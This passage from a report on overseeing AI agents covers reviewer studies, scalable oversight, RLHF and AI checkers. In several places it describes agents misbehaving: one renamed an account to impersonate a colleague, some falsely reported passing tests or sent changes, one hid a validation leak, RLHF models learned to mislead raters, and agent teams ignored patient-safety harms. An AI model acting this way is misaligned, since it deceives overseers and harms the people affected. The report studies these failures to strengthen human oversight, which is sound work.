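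#### Effects that outlast the correction

None of the 95 runs is known to have changed a system outside the agent's own workspace, so the study can't measure how often agents cause effects that nobody can undo. Wang and colleagues describe one such effect from another project. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not change the account's name back or unsend the message.

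Running the task again can do further damage. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated the external action in 53 percent of trials. If the Nevada agent had already ordered a payment, a reviewer who found the payroll mistake and restarted the task might cause a second payment. Review after the fact works best when the agent's actions don't become final until the review is finished.

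### What people miss in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research on how people check a computer-use agent, which operates a browser and other software. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, an interface that displays the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

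In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed this. One learned of it when Magentic-UI raised the question, and the other happened to be watching at the time. The researchers accepted assumptions like this unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count might have found more wrong answers.

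#### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter versions. In the second study, people saw a finished answer with one of three summaries and judged whether it was correct. They could still read the full trace.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged properly | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
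| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but it also took the longest. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors in each set were to find. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a proper judgement.

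#### Faster and more confident

The third study was a fairer comparison, in which 12 new participants each used both the ordinary trace and a redesigned one to check answers, half of which were wrong. The redesigned trace added a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions, and links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new trace and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new trace and 73 percent with the old, too small a difference to be meaningful in a study of this size. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The four-point difference came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old trace.

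When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new trace, compared with 3.6 with the old. The intervals around these results are wide enough to include no change in speed, and anything from almost no rise in misplaced confidence to a very large one. Still, a manager who saw reviewers working faster and with more confidence could easily conclude that the redesign had improved their checking, even though they caught no more errors than before.

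The checklist may have reassured reviewers. The researchers prepared it by hand but based it on the agent's own reasoning, so reviewers saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. A real system that generated its own checklist could make the same mistake.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

In the second study, some people defended a wrong answer because the process behind it seemed reasonable. They noted, for example, that the agent had visited the right website, looked in the right directory or followed steps they might have taken themselves. But an agent can choose a good method and carry out one step badly. An agent comparing aquarium passes might rightly decide to look up ticket prices and add them together, but then make up one of the prices.

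A reasonable-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose 30 percent of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should lower the estimated chance of an error only from 30 to about 29 percent. The evidence would be much stronger if wrong answers usually came from processes that looked strange.

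People can still find some errors this way. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, as the task required. An overview can reveal a missing step like this one, but people have to look at the details to find a badly executed step. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which focused most on the process.

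Participants also struggled when a summary left out the agent's process. Some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries. In the third study, many checked easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Showing that nothing is missing can take much more work than confirming a price.

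### Silent defects in short programs

People can miss errors even when the work is short. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests on two, and code with a defect that the tests didn't reveal on the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Each task involved a single function rather than a long workflow.

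Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, about as often as when they succeeded. An employer therefore couldn't find the bad reviews by asking people which ones they were unsure about.

The table shows how far people got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
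| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two other tasks, people fixed the defect in a different way. Almost everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

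A person can only think of that test if they know what might go wrong. This may be why people with more Python experience did better. The success rate was 16.7 percent among beginners, 39.1 percent among intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent among advanced ones. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so beginners succeeded in roughly two of 12 tasks and advanced programmers in eight of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

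People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code after they found the defect, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes wouldn't necessarily produce the same success rate.

#### The effect of finding out about a failure

People caught about 39 percent of silent defects before they had seen the agent visibly fail and 40 percent afterwards. Seeing a failure seemed to help only on the next task, and the evidence that the effect faded came from only six people.

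Feedback on their own reviews may have helped participants more. Halfway through, they saw how their first three programs had performed, and their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to make an additional check, but the checks they made were better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results. Reviewers at work might not improve in the same way, because they seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback.

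### Developers' shortcuts

Experienced developers also look for ways to avoid reading everything an agent produces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, and some relied on shortcuts.

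Some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of its work. They had often spent a long time writing the plan with the agent, and a plan is much easier to read than thousands of lines of code. If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows the risk of relying on tests, since all of its silent defects had passed the supplied tests.

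Developers also skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its list of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know enough to judge the result, some trusted the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for about a month. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

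Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as practical adaptations rather than laziness. Asking an agent to fix one problem can lead it to change other parts of the code, so a developer who wants to be certain has to review everything again. Developers were more careful when the stakes were higher. One who worked on a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

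The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and participants mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks. We can't tell from the interviews how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. But the reasons for using shortcuts seem likely to grow stronger as agents produce more work at a time.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a short summary of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the software's log of the agents' actions, using sessions from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims.

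Summaries sensibly leave out most actions, because readers don't need a sentence about each file an agent opened. But readers can't tell whether the omitted actions were routine. Summaries were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an incomplete summary gives almost no warning that something went wrong.

The researchers also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They didn't test human readers, who might infer more from their knowledge of the project.

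#### Plans that the agent didn't follow

Agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. This is often reasonable, because some information only becomes available during the work. Departing from the plan didn't make developers more likely to have to correct the code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then tested whether each summary looked more like the agent's plan or the log of its work. They sorted the steps in all three into broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared their order. When agents followed their plans, the summaries stayed close to the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the summaries resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55.

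This makes the first of the developers' shortcuts more dangerous. Suppose the Nevada agent plans to compare the payroll records with the cook's pay slips, can't open the pay slips and moves on. If its summary then says that it verified her wages, the summary will match the plan. A referee who compares them could mistake this for independent confirmation, even though the same agent wrote both. Only the log would show that the agent never read the pay slips.

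The study's measure is too coarse to show that a particular summary is false. With only six types of action and about four claims per summary, a summary can resemble the plan for several reasons, and the resemblance is not evidence of intent. Some individual cases are clearer. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed searches through the test files but no test run. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server but had never done so. It is unclear how common such claims are, because the language model that classified them often disagreed with a person who checked the same logs.

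### Choices that nobody mentioned

An agent can also make a choice that belongs to the user without pointing it out. The aquarium agent did this when it assumed the family lived out of state. A more serious example would be an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the results describe. The choice might be reasonable, but a user who doesn't know about it can't decide whether to accept it.

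Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors could find the decisions in an agent's work that needed checking. One part of their benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors saw the record up to that point and had to identify the relevant decision. With the ordinary record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. People might do better, particularly if they had set the task themselves, but the study didn't test them.

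They also describe five research tasks in which OpenAI's Codex agent failed to disclose an important problem until they added a review system. In one, a test of the connection to an outside service passed only because the agent reused an old response without contacting the service. In another, examples set aside for validation had ended up in the training data, so the apparent improvement was unreliable. Because these cases were selected, they can't show how often agents omit such problems. But a reviewer who read only the reported result would have had little reason to ask about either problem.

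Better instructions can settle only some of these choices in advance. Users in the first Microsoft study often changed what they wanted after seeing part of the result, and the agent met unexpected obstacles. If the agent asked about every small decision, users would again face constant prompts. A possible compromise is for the agent to list the assumptions that affected the result. The Microsoft participants liked having such a list, but the agent may leave some assumptions out.

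### When people check finished work successfully

Human review of finished work sometimes succeeds. A 2026 incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a human reviewer stopping a harmful code contribution. One incident can't establish a catch rate, but it is a reason not to read the experiments as proof that reviewers are useless. This kind of review can prevent harm because it happens before the contribution is accepted.

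A better display can also help people understand a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight participants questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With their interface, participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing dashboard.

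Speed and accuracy improved together in the AgentGUI study, unlike in the third Microsoft study. The tasks may explain the difference. The AgentGUI participants knew what they were looking for and had guidance on where to find it, while the Microsoft participants had to discover whether anything was wrong. A clearer timeline helps a reviewer see when the agent opened the payroll records, but the reviewer still has to think to ask whose records they were.

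### Whether length itself is the problem

Some evidence suggests that long traces are harder to check than short ones. When Sun and colleagues divided their real coding sessions by length, three AI monitors found correct evidence in an average of 67 percent of the shortest third and 42 percent of the longest third. But longer sessions may also involve harder tasks and subtler choices. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, Claude and the human labellers also agreed less often about where an error began when the runs were longer, though the long and short runs came from different systems.

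None of these studies varied the number of steps while holding the errors fixed. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, changing how much of an agent's history people saw and how it was organised, but they did not vary the history's length. A direct test could give reviewers the same wrong payroll record in traces of 10, 50 and 200 steps, adding only harmless steps to the longer ones. It would also need to vary the time allowed, because a reviewer with ten minutes has a minute per step in the shortest trace and three seconds per step in the longest.

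Length alone can't explain why reviewers miss errors. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in single-function programs, which they had time to read in full. Dividing an agent's work into smaller pieces would give each reviewer less to search, but they would still need to know what to test.

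## Using AI to help people judge, or to judge in their place

A reviewer who doesn't know what to test could get suggestions from another AI system. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods in which AI assistance lets people supervise work they could not judge unaided.

These methods are hard to test on the problems they are meant for, because there are no known right answers to check the reviewer's judgments against. Researchers therefore usually pick questions that experts can answer, have non-experts answer them with an AI assistant's help, and score the results against the experts' answers. They call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. In a test based on the cook's appeal, law students might judge draft rulings with an assistant's help, and experienced referees would supply the right answers.

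The students' score with the assistant should be compared with their unaided score, to see whether the assistant helps, and with the assistant's own score, to see whether the students add anything. Students who copied every answer from an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent without overseeing it.

### Critique, debate and decomposition

In critique, a model reads an output and lists possible flaws, and a person decides which are real. A critic reading the draft ruling in the cook's case might point out that it leaves out one witness's account of hearing the manager tell the cook not to come back. The referee no longer has to find the omission but still has to recognise that it is a problem. A critic given the same incomplete file as the drafting system can't point out the missing letter either.

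*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code that models had written. The AI critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. In the 2024 experiment, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

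AI critics can also review an agent's trace, the record of its actions. In the real coding sessions that Sun and colleagues used, AI monitors found a relevant piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Organising the trace into linked groups of actions changed that range to 37 to 61 percent. A reviewer who relied on these monitors would still get no useful pointer in many sessions.

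Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two equally able models argue for opposite answers, and a less able judge picks the winner. One model would argue that the cook resigned and the other that the manager dismissed her. The method assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, because the opponent can expose a lie. The judge has to follow the argument without being swayed by eloquence or their own prior beliefs.

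Debate can, in principle, leave the judge very little to check. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The challenger asks the other model for the value halfway through. If they agree on that value, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, the judge has only one step to check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a more general result, that with optimal play on both sides, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems the judge probably couldn't solve alone.

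Real debaters don't play optimally, and a dispute about whether a manager's words amounted to a dismissal has no intermediate result to check. A debater can also make an argument so long that the opponent can't find the faulty step, even though they know the conclusion is false. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument, and some newer versions of debate try to prevent it.

Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that a person can check. In the cook's case, the parts might be what the manager said on her last shift, whether she came in the next day, and how Nevada law treats a worker who leaves after such a conversation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines decomposition with debate. The models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a few simpler points, which a weaker judge then verifies.

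Here the person must be able to judge every part, and the parts together must be enough to decide the whole question. If a ruling depends on ten parts and a referee judges each correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60 percent. The list of parts can also be incomplete. If none of them covers whether the employer ever wrote to the cook, the referee can judge all ten correctly and still miss the letter.

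### How people did with help

Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching test in 2022, in which people who talked with a language model did better than either the model or unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the result also suggests that much of the gain came from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model. That strategy helps less as models come to know everything their users know.

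Early tests of debate gave mixed results too. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a passage they couldn't read in full. Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024, when they gave the debaters a story that the judges couldn't see. People were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate and 60 percent without one. Some of this gain probably came from the debaters' quotations, which showed the judges parts of the story. A reviewer who already has the whole file would gain less from quotations. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI models as judges. When no text was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

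#### Worse than copying the assistant

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on questions participants were unlikely to know the answers to. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

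People scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking with the AI for about seven minutes per question. They would have scored 75 percent by copying the AI's answers. The AI got 192 questions wrong, and people answered 72 of those correctly, or about 38 percent. Their overall score implies that they also answered incorrectly on about 18 percent of the questions the AI got right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these mistakes outnumbered the corrections.

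In 40 of the 72 catches, people drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from several questions, or did both. In 20, the AI had changed its answer before the person asked, so not all the catches came from good questioning.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. They scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, which isn't a reliable difference. They did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, which matters most for oversight, but the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate.

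In a second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Advice from the model on what to look up did not help overall.

#### A debate about mirror life

The largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people and ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some read a debate, while others questioned a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

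| What people used | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with answers combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the final score in the second row is consistent with guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, while guessing would produce 46 right answers on average. The group also started unusually low, which left more room to improve, and its final lead over the single-adviser group is small enough to be due to chance.

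Voting helps, as expected if people make different mistakes. When three people are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. But assigning three reviewers to each case cuts review capacity by two thirds. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

Several AI models that read no debate did far better than the people who read one. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8 percent of the time before the debate and 90.4 percent after it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The models' training data probably covered these subjects. Even so, on questions like these, an organisation that only wanted accurate answers would do better to ask a second model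 than to show a layperson a debate. AI judges also did better than people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. After debates, people were right 70.1 percent of the time, while models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

### When the system pulls further ahead

A method that works with today's systems may fail with a more capable one, because the reviewer doesn't improve at the same rate. Engels and colleagues measured this in 2025, using AI models as both the reviewer and the system under review. They used four games, including debate and a search for flaws deliberately hidden in code. They expressed ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11.

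*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that oversight succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best, succeeding 51.7 percent of the time at a gap of 400 points, compared with 10.0 percent for finding hidden flaws in code.

These figures come from a setup where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to work. If each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. The numbers describe games between models, so they can't predict how often a person would fail. Oversight by people also seems likely to get harder as the system gets stronger, at least where the system can argue for its own output. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with a single adviser when it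 was more able, and since the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate.

### Why approval can reward persuasion

Developers also use human judgements to train their systems, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. The model therefore learns to produce what people approve of, which may differ from what is right.

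If a share p of outputs is wrong, reviewers catch a share c of those and wrongly reject a share f of the correct ones, the approval rate is

(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

Suppose 30 percent of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 10 percent of the correct outputs. They then approve 72 percent of all outputs. If training halves the error rate to 15 percent, approval rises to 81 percent. Approval also rises to 81 percent if the error rate stays at 30 percent but wrong answers become more convincing, so that reviewers catch only 40 percent of them. The training signal is the same in both cases, but fewer than 6 percent of approved outputs are wrong in the first case, compared with 22 percent in the second.

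Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models by the usual method to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge an output. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but Nevada's referees might also catch more if they had more time.

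This feedback loop can happen even with a conscientious reviewer, because it depends on what the reviewer cannot see, whereas the one Mitchell and colleagues described depends on a tired or detached overseer. If a developer trained Nevada's system on records of which drafts referees signed, the system could learn to leave out testimony that complicates a ruling.

A model that replaces the human rater can be exploited too. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore be more useful for training models than the modest gains for human judges suggest. The commentator Zvi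 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the released model GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is an impression from use, not a measurement.

### AI checkers in place of people

An organisation with too few reviewers may let a second AI system do the checking. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Long computer tasks are harder to check. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, then swapped the instructions to create convincing failures. In one, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording drew a pentagon and did everything else correctly. The typical recording had 121 steps, and human contractors took an average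 of 15 minutes to review each mismatched recording.

On the difficult part of the test, the best AI judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90 percent of the failures but also 28 percent of the successes. Under the condition for useful review given earlier, such a judge reduces the number of mistakes only if more than about 24 percent of tasks have failed.

It would work better as a filter. If 100 of 1,000 tasks had failed, it would flag 90 of them, along with about 250 successful ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged tasks would check about a third as many and find a failure in roughly one in four, instead of one in ten. They would miss the other ten failures.

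#### Shared blind spots

Adding more AI checkers looks like a cheap way to catch the rest. If one checker misses a share m₁ of errors, another misses a share m₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss

m₁ × m₂

With miss rates of 10 percent, that is only 1 percent. As with human reviewers, though, their mistakes may coincide, because they share a blind spot, a kind of error that neither can recognise. Let b be the share of errors in that blind spot, and r the chance that a checker misses any other error. Then k checkers together miss

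b + (1 − b) × rᵏ

The second term shrinks with every extra checker, but b stays the same. The table applies this to the agency with 200 errors a day. Each checker alone misses 10 percent of the errors, and in the last column half of those misses come from a shared blind spot.

| AI checkers | Errors missed if mistakes are unrelated | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
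| 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Meanwhile, each added checker increases false alarms. If any checker can reject a decision, and each independently rejects 5 percent of correct decisions, three checkers together reject 14 percent of them, or about 1,400 a day.

Checkers are likely to share blind spots if they are copies of one model, learned from similar data or see the same incomplete file. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason, though they offer an economic argument, not a measurement. An agency can estimate the overlap by giving the second checker errors that the first one missed and counting how many it catches.

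Carro and colleagues offer some evidence that using a variety of models helps. They had panels of AI judges discuss the debates, after instructing some judges to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, which could be due to chance.

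Among the copies, judges in the minority who had the right answer also abandoned it in 16.5 percent of cases, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 8.6 percent. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The judges were instructed what to believe, so these figures may not apply to judges who really disagree.

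#### Judging research proposals

Most of these tests have known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question with no known answer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

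Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a score can be off by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, so doing well at other tasks did not guarantee good judgement here.

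The errors were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but its overall score implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. Several copies of a model with a bias like this would outvote a person who was right.

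The human figure of 77 percent needs some caution because it describes cases that the researchers found easy. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. The other cases may have no expert answer to score a model against. The researchers also revised their scores after talking to each other, while each model judged alone.

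#### When each agent leaves the problem to the others

The formula for blind spots assumes that every checker tries as hard in a group as it would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that AI agents often don't. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Treating even the 27 test patients needed to reach 95 percent would have brought the average to $1,445, so the software couldn't meet both targets and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

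The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with software from teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than with software from a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

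A project manager gave each of the eight other agents one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the teams' disadvantage on the sepsis task shrank by 84 percent. The link was much weaker on the news task. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because a language model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and all the agents were Claude models.

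Agents that reviewed one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when instructed to test the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write the safety requirements for everyone. An organisation that adds a second or third AI checker should therefore measure how the group performs instead of multiplying the miss rates from separate tests.

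### Answers that people can check without understanding them

People can check some outputs without understanding or trusting the system that produced them. For example, anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them. The forum writer frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can give even untrusted AI systems tasks with an easily verified numerical result, although people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

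Mathematical proofs can have this property too. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, and a person or an AI supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The proof can run to a million lines that nobody reads. In November 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

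A person still has to check that the formal statement, including the definitions it relies on, means what they intended, and that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, but mistakes in the statement can be subtle. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a theorem about differences may not mean what it seems to. The amount of checking depends on the length of the statement, not the length of the proof. Of the methods here, checking formal proofs comes closest to oversight that keeps working as the system becomes more capable than its reviewer.

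Few administrative or medical decisions are like this. If Nevada's system applied published rules to a form, as suggested earlier, a machine could prove that a denial follows from the entry "resigned without good cause", but not that the entry is true. It also couldn't determine what counts as a good cause in a situation the rules don't cover. In medicine, software can verify that a dose is below the maximum for a patient's weight, but not that the diagnosis is right or that the patient would accept the side effects.

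These checks can still handle part of a review. In the cook's case, software could confirm that she filed her appeal before the deadline, that the statute is in force and that the weekly payment was calculated correctly from her recorded wages. The referee could then spend the whole review on the testimony and on whether the file is complete.

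## The reviewer's time and authority, and what the law requires

A reviewer who suspects that an output is wrong still needs time to look into it and authority to change it. Suppose the Nevada referee reads in the draft that the hotel cook resigned, but vaguely remembers a witness who contradicted this. Finding that testimony in a five-hour recording could take half an hour, and if the referee disagrees with the draft, the agency will investigate the disagreement afterwards. With 20 more drafts to review that day, the referee may sign without checking. Records of two deployed systems suggest how common this can become when reviewers have the final say only formally.

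### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to screen claims for routine tests and treatments. The system flags a claim for denial if the patient's diagnosis isn't on the company's list of those that justify the procedure. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors.

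A 2023 ProPublica investigation, which drew on internal records and interviews with former employees, reported that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. Reviewing them for three minutes each would have taken about three years of full-time work.

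Any of these doctors could have understood the matching rule, so a more interpretable system wouldn't have helped them. They lacked the patient's file and the time to read it. One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

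The denials were also worthwhile because the reviews were fast. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims properly would probably have cost more than the denials saved. An organisation in this position has a financial reason not to give its reviewers more time.

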